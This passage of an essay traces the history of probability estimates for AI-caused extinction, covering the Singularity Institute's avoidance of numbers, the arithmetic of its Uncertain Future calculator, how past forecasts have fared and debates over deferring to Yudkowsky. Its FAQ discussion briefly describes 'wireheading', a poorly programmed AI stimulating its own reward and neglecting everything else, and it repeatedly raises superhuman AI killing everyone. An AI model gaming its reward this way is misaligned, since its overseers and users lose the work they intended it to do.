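- how likely an AI is to be unfriendly, friendly, or so lacking in motivation that it does nothing;
- whether a superhuman mind would be dangerous without advanced nanotechnology;
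- why most AI researchers disagreed.

The last item on the list was the Fermi paradox. The critic reasoned that if alien AIs had consumed everything around them, astronomers should see the results, so perhaps such AIs were not the greatest danger.

One reader said that the critic would be disappointed, because there would be no data until the danger had either killed everyone or passed. People could divide the problem into parts and estimate each one, but every estimate would rest on intuition and be accurate only to within a factor of ten or so. The reader suspected that the Institute offered no numbers because rough ones would only give people who had already made up their minds "something to attack".

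The critic was asking only for a formula into which people could put their own guesses, which is less than this reader assumed. It would let them see which assumptions mattered and compare AI with global warming or grey goo. The figures did not have to survive academic review, and people could use the formula despite the lack of data.

Another person, who referred to "our purposes" and apparently spoke for the Institute, said that in their professional opinion such a paper "wouldn't be useful". They cited long experience and a psychological model of human rationality, but did not explain what either had shown. They added that the critic was welcome to try writing the paper, and the critic declined, giving a lack of education as the reason. Someone else said that the argument was really complex and that nobody who understood it had found time to spell it out. A third commenter disagreed and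 summarized it in a few paragraphs, but gave no probabilities.

Goertzel, who also replied, would have liked to see the argument set out formally, but he expected the resulting probability to be so widely spread that it supported almost no firm conclusion. It would not show that an AI without proven safety would almost certainly be disastrous, or that it almost certainly wouldn't be. If he was right, the Institute's supporters had a reason to be nervous about the exercise, because a wide range would have undermined the words "highly likely". It would also have been awkward for people who dismissed the danger.

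Another commenter mocked a common pattern in such discussions, in which someone gives a probability for a technology that doesn't exist, says it comes from Bayesian calculations, and falls silent when asked to show them. The commenter added that a made-up number is still made up after you put it through a formula. Yudkowsky would have agreed, but this doesn't address the critic's complaint, which was about people who gave no numbers.

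### Testing the other explanations

Data on the risk from AI really was lacking, as Yudkowsky had explained in his 2008 chapter by contrasting AI with asteroids. A commenter on Less Wrong added that even the risk from engineered diseases is easier to assess than the risk from AI, because researchers can study natural diseases.

Other people published figures despite the lack of data. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom gave his subjective opinion that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. Leslie had published his 30 percent in 1996, and Kurzweil his "better than even" in 1999. All three figures cover every danger together, and Bostrom's also includes disasters that people might survive. Figures for AI alone were harder to find in print, but a commenter in the 2010 discussion recalled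 that Bostrom put the chance of AI by 2100 near 50 percent and the existential risk, if it was built, near 20 percent. Together, those figures put the risk from AI this century at about 10 percent.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on AI risk, replies more broadly that when people can't avoid a choice, they have to work with rough probabilities based on expert judgement. The engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to draw on either. Donors to the Singularity Institute faced such a choice, since keeping their money was also a decision. They had to judge the odds, and the Institute's silence left them with less information.

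Fear of losing credibility is a plausible explanation, because some of the Institute's own sympathizers worried about its credibility. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a Less Wrong post of August 2010, claimed that donations to the Institute made extinction more likely, because its staff were making "uncredible claims" that put people off the whole subject. In the discussion, the author's main example was Yudkowsky's high opinion of the value of his own work, not any estimate of the chance of extinction. One commenter warned that softening public statements for one audience can drive away another, and that people would ask Yudkowsky for his real opinion anyway.

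Fear of giving opponents a target explains the Institute's lack of numbers better than fear of sounding alarmist, since a critic can attack "60 percent" more easily than "probably". If the Institute had mainly wanted to avoid sounding alarmist, it should have avoided alarming words too. It did so to some extent in its 2010 introduction for outsiders, but in his 2008 chapter Yudkowsky called superhuman intelligence probably the most dangerous risk people face.

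The opposite worry was that a low figure would let people dismiss the danger, and Yudkowsky plainly felt it. He advised colleagues to dispute any claim that the risk was below 5 percent because, he explained, such a claim works emotionally as a "knockdown argument" unless somebody counters it. This worry helps explain why he gave minimum figures instead of estimates. But if he thought the risk was high, it does not explain why he gave no estimate, since a high one would have countered the claim more strongly.

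Some people thought even a small risk was enough to settle what to do. One commenter in the 2010 discussion calculated that a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone was morally equivalent to killing 6.5 million people for certain. Another thought research on Friendly AI was urgent if the chance of a hard takeoff was above about 2 percent. For people who reasoned like this, a precise estimate would not have changed the conclusion. But someone soon replied to the first commenter that if the same machine had a 0.2 percent chance of saving humanity, refusing to switch it on would be just as bad. Weighing those two chances against each other requires at least rough numbers for both.

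It is also hard to give odds for something that depends on what people do next. Governments might act on a high estimate, which would then turn out to be too high. A high estimate might also discourage the people working on the problem. A forecaster can deal with the first difficulty by giving a separate figure for each course of action, as Yudkowsky did in 2000 when he compared a Sysop with private uploading. There is some evidence that the second difficulty, morale, affected him.

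Finally, the Institute may not have done the analysis that firm numbers would require. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, published a long criticism, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had not been answered "in clear argumentative writing". An organization that had not written out its main arguments clearly was unlikely to have attached probabilities to each step. The Institute also used words instead of numbers in forecasts about matters other than extinction. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, an early version of an Institute paper, gives only a "significant probability" that people will create human-level AI within a century.

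### What Yudkowsky has said since

Yudkowsky still had probabilities in mind. In the 2011 discussion in which he put the risk from badly made AI above 10 percent, he refused to say when it might arrive. He said he had no logical way of knowing and was reluctant to make up an answer. But in the draft of a later paper, he wrote that even "I don't know" has to correspond to some spread of probability over the decades. He gave his own middle estimate for the date as about 2035 and Carl Shulman's as about 2080. When a reader pointed out the dates, he considered deleting them and saying only that the two estimates were 45 years apart. He thought trying to time the intelligence explosion was largely a distraction.

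Yudkowsky was more uncomfortable with questions about whether his own work would succeed. Some time after the Institute changed its name in 2013, Shulman complained on Less Wrong that Yudkowsky had answered such questions by talking about the state of mind he needed for his work. Yudkowsky asked Anna Salamon what she remembered, and she recalled him saying roughly that it would be hard to do first-rate research while giving it a 1 percent chance of success. She also said that he had avoided giving probabilities in many settings and had sometimes discouraged others from discussing them, but that she had never heard him openly defend believing something false.

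Yudkowsky said it annoyed him to be asked for the Institute's chance of preventing a disaster. He considered the question "wasted motion" and a trap, because an honest answer would make him look arrogant. He would rather do the work and let people argue afterwards about what the odds had been. One reply granted that he might look arrogant but pointed out that people needed such estimates to decide which project to support. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone unless the Institute succeeded would also reveal their estimate of the chance of disaster by answering.

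Since then his public statements have become much gloomier, but he has still described the risk mainly in words rather than numbers. In a March 2023 essay for TIME, he wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the Institute's president, published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title doesn't hedge the outcome, but it gives no probability that anyone will build such an AI.

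## Did the Singularity Institute ever try to calculate the odds?

The Singularity Institute built a calculator for the date of human-level AI, but not for the chance that such an AI would kill people. On the calculator's website, The Uncertain Future, visitors entered their own beliefs about computers, brain science and disasters, and got graphs of how likely human-level AI was by each year up to 2070. One graph showed the chance of a catastrophe, but only the kind that would interrupt AI research.

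According to *Uncertain Future*, a Singularity Institute note that accompanies the code, Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon, Thomas McCabe, Michael Anissimov, Rolf Nelson and two colleagues did most of the work on the tool in summer 2008. Yudkowsky published his essay against invented numbers that summer. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues presented the tool at a conference in Spain in July 2009, in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*. They knew of almost no earlier attempt to forecast AI as a whole with formal methods. The Institute announced the tool's release that December.

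### Nine questions

On the home page, The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, the makers promised to help visitors decide when somebody would invent human-level AI. They divided the problem into nine questions:

| Question | What the visitor estimated |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whether human-level AI is possible in principle |
| 2 | When computing power per dollar will stop growing exponentially |
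| 3 | How much computing power it takes to simulate a human brain |
| 4 | How much money the best-funded project will have |
| 5 | When brain science will be good enough to copy a brain |
| 6 | When somebody will build an AI that is not a copy of a brain |
| 7 | The risk of a nuclear war that delays AI by decades or centuries |
| 8 | The risk of any other disaster that does the same |
| 9 | How far people will improve human intelligence, in five parts |

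Visitors answered question 1 with a single percentage. For most of the other questions, they dragged a curve across a graph until its middle and width matched what they believed. Beside many questions, the makers listed published opinions, with buttons that loaded the makers' interpretation of each. On question 1, visitors could load 5 percent for the philosopher John Searle, who argued that no program is sufficient for thinking, or 90 percent for Stephen Hawking. People who knew nothing about nuclear war could use an expert's figure and concentrate on other questions.

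The makers set out the arithmetic in a series of technical notes. In *A5 Math* they calculated the chance of an AI copied from the brain by multiplying three probabilities:

P(brain-like AI by 2030) = P(AI is possible) × P(hardware is good enough by 2030) × P(brain science is good enough by 2030)

If a visitor's answers put these three probabilities at 90, 60 and 20 percent, multiplying them gives about 11 percent. Hardware counts as good enough when the best-funded project can afford as much computing power as a brain needs, so the hardware probability depends on the answers to questions 2, 3 and 4.

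The makers then added the chance of an AI built some other way, and adjusted the date for improved human intelligence. *A9 Math* measures progress in research years. If AI would otherwise arrive in 2060, but more intelligent scientists complete ten extra years of research by 2050, it arrives in 2050. The model assumes that a million people working for one year achieve as much as a thousand people working for a thousand years. This is doubtful, because some research can't start until earlier research is finished.

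The last graph showed the chance of "disruption", which the makers defined in *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above* as either human-level AI or a catastrophe that halts all scientific progress. The formula, from *A10 Math*, is:

P(disruption) = P(disaster) + P(AI) − P(disaster) × P(AI)

The subtraction avoids counting the same possibility twice. With a 40 percent chance of disaster and a 50 percent chance of AI, the chance of disruption is 70 percent.

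### Why not tell one story?

Rayhawk and colleagues complained that the best-known futurists each described a single future. They noted that Kurzweil, in his 2005 book, gave ranges of dates without saying how likely each was. The site's makers made fun of this style of forecasting on the home page with the example of John Smith, who invents a particular widget in September 2038 and uses it to build an AI.

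Their main reason was that even experts put too much confidence in a future they can easily picture. A nuclear war between the United States and China over Taiwan can seem more likely than a nuclear war for any reason, though the second includes the first. People who plan around one vivid story also neglect everything else that could happen.

Every extra step makes a story less likely, so entering each belief separately shows users how unlikely any one story is. Rayhawk and colleagues reported that many users' answers gave their favourite scenario less than half of the total probability.

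They also wanted heavy tails, meaning a noticeable probability for values far from the middle of the curve. For most questions they used a lognormal curve, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the quantity by ten. They explained in The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* that this suits quantities people can't estimate even to within a factor of ten.

The computer scientist John McCarthy had said that human-level AI might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take as long as 500. The Singularity Institute turned this into a probability curve with a median date of about 2150. The curve gives AI a one in twenty chance of arriving before about 2044 and the same chance of arriving after about 2375. It also gives about a 13 percent chance of AI by 2070, which the median alone doesn't show.

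### Disaster as an obstacle to AI

None of the nine questions was about the chance that AI itself would be fatal. The closest, question 8, was about disasters that would set back progress toward AI. The examples were runaway climate change, an engineered plague, self-copying nanomachines, economic collapse, a world dictatorship that restricts technology, and "something unknown". A disaster caused by superhuman AI could not be on the list because it would come too late to delay human-level AI.

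The tool is therefore relevant to only the second of the four events that people in this history gave odds on, which is that humanity dies before superhuman AI arrives. It matches that event only loosely, because it also counts disasters that would just delay research by decades.

Every imagined history in The Uncertain Future ends at a disaster, at the arrival of AI or in 2070, whichever comes first. Its *Uncertain Future Math* lists five results: the chance of brain-like AI, of any AI, of a major disaster, of any AI once improved human intelligence is included, and of disruption. A 70 percent chance of disruption could mean that people expect to be rescued, to be killed or to be set back by a plague.

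The makers wrote in the FAQ that an intelligence explosion could be catastrophic if the AI lacked carefully programmed goals that were friendly to humans, and referred readers to Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, but they gave no odds. The same FAQ has an entry for "wireheading", which they defined as a poorly programmed AI stimulating its own pleasure center and neglecting everything else. None of the questions is about an AI's behaviour, so the entry may be left over from a question they dropped.

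The Uncertain Future contained no estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, and visitors could not use it to produce one. Rayhawk and colleagues called the tool an early trial with many simplifications and hoped to add more variables, so the omission doesn't show that they were avoiding the subject.

The missing calculation is a simple multiplication of the chance that AI arrives by 2070 and the chance that it then kills everyone. *Map of AI Futures*, a later personal project by someone else, does calculate the chances of good, ambiguous and existentially bad outcomes from conditional probabilities that users enter. It is harder to justify a figure for how likely AI is to kill everyone. Decades of computer prices help with question 2, but there is no similar record of how superhuman machines behave.

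### Martin Rees's 50 percent

For question 8, the makers cited Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, as putting the odds of human extinction this century at 50 percent. The curve they offered for Rees is centered at −2.3010 on a logarithmic scale, which is 10^−2.3010, or 0.005.

That figure is a yearly rate. In *A8 Math* the makers explained that visitors were entering the logarithm of the expected number of disasters per year. The curve for Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who estimated a 1 percent yearly risk of nuclear war, confirms the scale: its middle is at −2, or 0.01. To find the chance of at least one disaster over a longer period, the makers used this formula, given here for a rate that stays the same:

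P(disaster within T years) = 1 − e^(−rate × T)

At 0.5 percent a year, the chance over a century is about 39 percent, not the 50 percent attributed to Rees. The makers did not explain how they got 0.005, but it equals 50 percent divided by 100 years.

Dividing gives too low a rate because a world that has already ended can't end again. A rate of 0.005 does produce an average of half a disaster per century, but the average includes centuries with more than one. About 61 percent of centuries would have no disaster, 30 percent would have one and 9 percent would have two or more. To find the yearly risk that adds up to 50 percent, one has to solve:

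(1 − yearly risk)^100 = 0.5

The answer is about 0.69 percent.

| Yearly risk | Over 100 years | From 2010 to 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50%, as in the tool | 39% | 26% |
| 0.69%, as Rees's figure requires | 50% | 34% |

Even with the right yearly rate, visitors would have seen 34 percent instead of 50, because the graph stopped in 2070. Dividing a century's risk by 100 to get a yearly rate causes little error when the risk is small. A 1 percent risk over a century is almost exactly 0.01 percent a year. But a 90 percent risk divided the same way would come out as 59 percent over the century.

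The spread of Rees's curve also raises the result. Its makers gave the yearly rate a 90 percent chance of lying between about 0.17 and 1.5 percent. The chance of disaster by 2070 is about 9 percent at the bottom of that range and about 59 percent at the top. These average 34 percent, well above the 26 percent at the middle rate, because the high rate adds more to the chance than the low rate subtracts. Averaged over the whole curve, the chance is about 29 percent.

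The effect is much larger for the curve the makers offered for Nick Bostrom, who had warned that people may underestimate such disasters because nobody survives to record them:

| Curve | Middle yearly rate | 90% range | By 2070, at the middle rate | By 2070, averaged over the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rees | 0.5% | 0.17% to 1.5% | 26% | 29% |
| Bostrom | 0.2% | 0.01% to 3.9% | 11% | 23% |

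Rees's middle rate is two and a half times Bostrom's, but the final figures are fairly close. Most of the danger in Bostrom's curve comes from its heavy upper tail, which a single best guess would leave out.

Rees's figure did not fit question 8 exactly. It covered extinction from every cause, including nuclear war, which belonged under question 7. A visitor who loaded Hellman's curve for question 7 and Rees's for question 8 would count nuclear war twice, and at the middle rates would get a 59 percent chance of disaster by 2070. But Rees's figure could also be too low, because question 8 included disasters much milder than extinction. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, Rees had given the fifty-fifty odds for the survival of civilization, which could collapse without everyone dying.

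The help text for question 8 contains a bigger error. The makers reported an estimate, based on John Leslie's doomsday argument, of a 0.4 to 0.8 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070. They converted this to 0.67 to 1.3 percent per decade, but the risk in one decade can't exceed the total risk over all six. The figures should have been about 0.07 to 0.13 percent.

### What the guesses were worth

The makers defended using made-up probabilities by describing someone who looks left and right for cars before crossing a road. The person never looks up for falling anvils, and so clearly thinks cars are more likely, despite having no statistics on anvils. The makers concluded that people can refuse to state probabilities, but that "refusing to *have* probabilities is much harder". They added that a human colony on Mars is plainly more likely than one on Neptune, so people must know something about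 events that have never happened.

These examples show that people can rank possibilities, but a ranking gives much less information than a numerical probability. Someone can be sure that Mars is the more likely possibility without knowing whether its chance is 1 percent or 30 percent.

The tool was most useful for finding out why people disagreed. On question 3, the curve for Kurzweil is centered at about 10^14.5 operations a second and the curve for Bostrom at about 10^19.3, roughly 63,000 times as many. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, the hardware for Bostrom's figure arrives about 24 years later. Two people who agreed about everything else could trace their different dates to that one question and look for evidence about it.

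The makers warned in the FAQ about anchoring and about people's tendency to draw their curves too narrow. The tool itself encouraged anchoring by supplying default curves and buttons with other people's numbers.

They also admitted that the model treated the answers as unrelated when they often are not. If copying a brain requires every neuron, both the hardware and the brain science will take longer. By multiplying their separate chances, the model underestimated the chance that both would be ready by a given year.

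The graphs also did not show how unsure a visitor was. One visitor might be certain of a yearly rate that gives a 29 percent chance of disaster by 2070. Another might load Rees's curve, under which the chance could easily be 9 percent or 59. Both would see 29 percent. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, illustrates the difficulty with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, and one of them has a star. One in three is a reasonable guess for the chance of rolling a star, but the true chance could be anything from one in six to four in six, because any of the three unseen sides might also have a star. A person deciding how to bet may need to know that range as well as the guess.

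## How well have these statements held up?

Most of the forecasts whose deadlines have passed were wrong. Nobody fought a war with nanotechnology, the Singularity Institute did not build a superhuman AI, and Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in the twentieth century. Vinge's forecast is still open, because his window for superhuman intelligence runs to 2030. Nobody can yet judge most of the statements about extinction, because they either have no deadline or apply only once somebody builds a superhuman AI.

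### Forecasts with dates

| Forecast | Year made | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, "more probable than not" | 1965 | Wrong |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 1993 | Open |
| Yudkowsky: nanowar, 2003 at the earliest and most realistically before 2015 | 1999 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky: a seed AI passes human intelligence, most realistically in 2020 | 1999 | At least six years too early |
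| Singularity Institute: its own AI passes human intelligence between 2005 and 2020 | 2000 | Wrong |
| Voss: AI within ten years, probably within five | 2007 | Wrong |

A missed date doesn't show how sure the forecaster was, so it is hard to say how much each of these mistakes should count. The exception is Yudkowsky's forecast for nanotechnology itself, which he gave a 95 percent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. If he split the other 5 percent evenly, he gave only a 2.5 percent chance to a date after 2020. Someone who gave that a 50 percent chance assigned 20 times as much probability to what happened. Yudkowsky could answer that his forecast assumed progress would continue at its current rate and that progress slowed down, but a forecaster has to allow for that.

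The Institute also called its dates a guess that depended heavily on funding. But more money would probably not have made the forecast correct, because nobody had built a superhuman AI by 2020, including companies with far larger budgets.

Yudkowsky's date for seed AI may turn out to be one of his better ones. If a machine passes human intelligence in 2030, his date will have been ten years too early. The Institute later drew a curve from John McCarthy's "five years or 500", and its median of about 2150 would be 120 years too late.

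Vinge was right that superhuman intelligence would not arrive before 2005. Whether it will arrive by 2030 depends partly on what counts as superhuman, because AI has already passed people at some very difficult work. In September 2026 Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That does not meet Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity.

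Forecasters disagree about how long the rest will take. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in November 2026 that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, which would meet Vinge's deadline. In Patel's "AI researchers debate what we should do next", from the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a middle estimate for full automation. If Vinge turns out to be right about the date, he will deserve credit for his reasoning about hardware and timing, but not for anything he wrote about whether people would survive.

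### Statements nobody can score yet

Kurzweil's "better than even" chance covers a century, and decades of it remain. Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate, that humanity had at most a 30 percent chance of "making it", has no end date. He expected humanity to create a Singularity if it survived. That has not happened yet, so by his standard humanity is still in danger, and nobody can yet say whether it will make it.

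Conditional forecasts can be tested only if their conditions are met. Yudkowsky gave the Sysop a 10 to 70 percent chance of working, but nobody has built one. He later claimed that badly made AI had a better than 10 percent chance of wiping people out, which can't be tested until somebody builds an AI capable of doing so.

### What survival teaches

People can still learn something from having survived. Suppose two invented forecasters, Petra and Sam, estimated in 1999 the chance that a catastrophe would kill everyone by 2015. Petra said 70 percent and Sam said 1 percent, which left survival chances of 30 and 99 percent. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Sam by 0.99 / 0.30, or about 3.3 to 1.

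This evidence is weaker than it may sound. If a coin lands heads twice in a row, that favours the theory that it is two-headed over the theory that it is fair by 4 to 1, but few people would be convinced that it was two-headed. Somebody who had good reason in 1999 to trust Petra nine times as much as Sam should still trust her almost three times as much.

Survival counts heavily only against people who were nearly certain of disaster:

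| Petra's chance of catastrophe by 2015 | How far survival favours Sam |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 |
| 70% | 3.3 to 1 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 |

None of these rows is Yudkowsky's score, because his 70 percent had no deadline.

The reason Petra was wrong also matters. She might have reached 70 percent by giving nanoweapons a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2015 and a 78 percent chance of killing everyone if they did. The weapons never arrived, so her 90 percent looks too high, but her 78 percent remains untested. Similarly, people learn very little about how dangerous superhuman AI would be from having survived until 2026 without it. Nothing so far has contradicted a forecaster who said in 1999 that such a machine would not exist before 2030 but would certainly kill everyone once it did.

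### Only survivors can keep score

Petra could complain that the test is unfair, because nobody would be alive to confirm it if she had been right.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) made a similar argument about natural disasters. In its example, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in each million years, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. Among the histories that leave survivors, only one in eleven includes an eruption. Survivors who relied on their own past would therefore underestimate the chance of an eruption by a factor of 5.5. For events certain to kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues thought people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

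Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that beliefs should depend on the evidence people have, whether or not they could have had any other. If a woman fishes with a net that has six-inch holes, she catches only large fish and learns nothing about small ones. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, people could not have found a fatal eruption in their past, but their existence is evidence that such eruptions are rare.

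Thomas also imagined a Martian who studies the Earth and would survive whatever happened there. The Martian can plainly treat the long survival of life on Earth as a sign that the planet is fairly safe. A human with the same records knows everything relevant that the Martian knows, and so should draw the same conclusion.

The calculation about supervolcanoes is correct, but it leaves out half of the evidence, which is the fact that humanity survived. Suppose people find traces of one eruption in eleven periods, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is one in two or one in eleven. Humanity is about 280 times as likely to survive all eleven periods at the lower rate. Given that it did survive, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. Overall, the evidence favours the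 lower rate by about 70 to 1.

Rose (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that shares its title with the paper, put the chance of eventually agreeing with the paper entirely at more than 80 percent. In the comments, a user called trammell considered a yearly risk of extinction that was equally likely to be one in two or one in ten. After people survive the first year, the chance that the higher figure is correct falls from 50 percent to about 36. This result follows from ordinary reasoning about evidence and from both of the main rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Under one rule, people reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who exists, and under the other, from everyone who might have existed.

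Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that the rules can give different answers if there is a second inhabited planet. Under the first rule, the chance falls only to about 39 percent. So a second planet may slightly weaken the evidence from survival, but it doesn't remove it. Keeping the chance at 50 percent would require a rule that leaves out how many worlds had survivors to begin with, and trammell did not think anybody had defended one.

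Sam therefore keeps nearly all of the 3.3 to 1 advantage over Petra. If Thomas is right, the Brookhaven safety study was also justified in treating the Earth's survival as evidence, although Tegmark and Bostrom had criticized it for doing so.

### Should the early forecasts count against the later ones?

Ben Garfinkel of the AI policy organization GovAI thought Yudkowsky's early forecasts were a reason to rely less on his later ones. He made this case in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* in June 2022, after Yudkowsky had written an essay that treated human extinction by AI as almost certain. Garfinkel took the danger seriously, and put the existential risk from AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, but thought his estimates deserved no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had studied the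 subject for a long time.

He gave five examples of what he saw as overconfidence:

- In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and, by default, human extinction.
- In about 2001 he expected his own small team to build a superhuman AI within a decade or so. Documentation for Flare, the Institute's programming language, promised to solve problems that no other language realistically could.
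- In 2008 he expected a few programmers with modest computers to find some deep insights and set off an intelligence explosion.
- By the early 2010s he treated the case for danger from AI as nearly conclusive, although Garfinkel saw important gaps in it.
- In the mid-2010s he relied on a theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI would behave.

Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account.

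The fourth example includes a number that Yudkowsky did not publish at the time. He later recalled that in those years he had put the chance of doom at around 50 percent. This comes from memory rather than a dated statement, but it is consistent with his 2011 claim that the risk was "easily larger than 10%". If he remembered correctly, the minimum he gave in public was about a fifth of his actual estimate.

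The 2008 forecast was wrong about computers. Modern AI depends on enormous amounts of computing power and data, whose importance Hanson had stressed more than Yudkowsky did. But Hanson was wrong to praise Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel called a dead end. Garfinkel also expected the prediction of a sudden jump to fail, but its failure now looks less certain than it did in 2022. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" that, by a basic measure of how well OpenAI's models predict text, progress since early 2026 had been about seven times as fast as from 2022 through 2025. That is still far slower than the jump within days or hours that Yudkowsky had thought possible.

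Garfinkel raised several objections to his own case, and his readers added more. Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and one reader compared it to a bad high-school essay. Garfinkel answered that twenty is not so young, and that Yudkowsky had founded an organization to prevent the disaster he predicted, which students who write bad essays don't usually do. He also thought the old forecast was much like the new one, since both predicted that a new technology would soon kill everybody. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky deserved credit for acting on his beliefs, because most people with alarming opinions do nothing about them.

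Yudkowsky had also disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel knew this, but thought Yudkowsky had explained why he took so long to see the danger of AI, not why he had been so confident about dates. The distinction is fair, though Yudkowsky may have become more careful about dates without writing about it.

The selection of examples is a more serious problem. Garfinkel called them cherry-picked and said a full review would be more favorable to Yudkowsky. He defended the choice by saying that Yudkowsky had a very high reputation and often drew attention to his own successes. But without the full list, nobody can tell how bad the record is. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes forty predictions at 95 percent confidence should expect to get two wrong, and an essay covering only those two would make the forecaster look unreliable.

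Garfinkel had originally wanted to argue that Yudkowsky's work had rested on a dramatic and overconfident belief at each stage of his career. That would have been a much stronger point than citing two bad guesses out of forty. He dropped the argument from the essay because he was not sure he could defend it. When he repeated it in the comments, a reader pointed out that his two clearest examples came from the same early period. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly supported his conclusion about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky.

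The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that Yudkowsky had worked on the danger from AI when almost everybody else ignored it. Ngo called a mixed record "the price of entry" for new subjects, because only people who never make bold claims avoid embarrassing mistakes. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted people to correct for that and still give his ideas a lot of weight. Garfinkel replied that the first person to take a theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, since some people are early because they believe more than the evidence supports.

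Ngo and Garfinkel were partly answering different questions. Ngo was concerned with which ideas deserve attention, and Garfinkel with which numbers to believe. The numbers matter when people have to divide their money between dangers. Preventing extinction by an engineered plague makes a difference in half of all futures if the risk that AI kills everyone is 50 percent, but in only one in 10,000 if that risk is 99.99 percent.

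In the two clearest mistakes on Garfinkel's list, Yudkowsky overestimated how fast technology would move. He set too early a date both for nanotechnology destroying humanity and for his own AI saving it. Since one mistake was pessimistic and the other optimistic, together they don't show a bias toward doom. They are a good reason to distrust his dates, but a weaker reason to distrust his opinion of what a superhuman AI would do once it existed.

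### Numbers without arguments

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who discussed such risks in Bio(un)ethical's *#18 David Thorstad*, objected to unsupported probabilities of any size. In December 2025 he criticized a common way of arguing about the distant future, in which someone makes a surprising claim, admits that the evidence is thin, and suggests giving it a probability of only 1 percent. If enough lives are at stake, even that is enough to decide what people should do.

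Thorstad pointed out that anybody can invent claims like this. His example was that everyone in the future might be tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and he would put the chance of that below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless such stories are possible, and since most of them contradict one another, nearly all must have tiny probabilities. He concluded that a strong and implausible claim should start with a very low probability, and that anyone who wants a higher one has to argue for it.

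Thorstad was criticizing claims about the value of preventing extinction, not the early singularitarians. But Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in March 2000, when he said nobody knew enough to put the Sysop's chance of working below 10 percent. On Thorstad's view, that lack of knowledge didn't justify a figure as high as 10 percent, because a plan as detailed as the Sysop needed evidence before anyone gave it such good odds.

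The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the people Thorstad criticized, replied that he had used 1 percent only to illustrate the arithmetic. He also thought Thorstad was treating his own sense of what is implausible as the default and asking everyone else to prove him wrong. A third participant thought the carol story was a poor comparison because it is far more specific than the claims Thorstad was attacking, nobody has ever argued for it, and hardly anybody would want it to happen, whereas people generally want to make the world safer.

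The same reply also supports the general claim that superhuman AI might kill everyone. This could happen in many ways, and supporters of the claim have given reasons that others can examine. The claim therefore doesn't belong with the carols, but Thorstad's rule still applies to any figure attached to it, including a reassuring one. Saying there is a 99 percent chance that a superhuman AI will be harmless is also a strong claim about something that has never happened.

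### Odds in 2025 and 2026

People now state their odds much more openly than the Institute did before 2010. The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, is itself a forecast, though nobody can test it until someone builds superhuman AI. Some researchers at AI companies give personal figures in public. According to the Center for AI Safety's "AISN #81", from September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction above 10 percent within a decade, while judging current models to be low-risk. Unlike Yudkowsky's 1999 figure, this one has a deadline. But humanity's survival to 2036 would favor a forecast of 1 percent over one of 10 percent by only 1.1 to 1, because the two forecasts imply survival chances of 99 and 90 percent.
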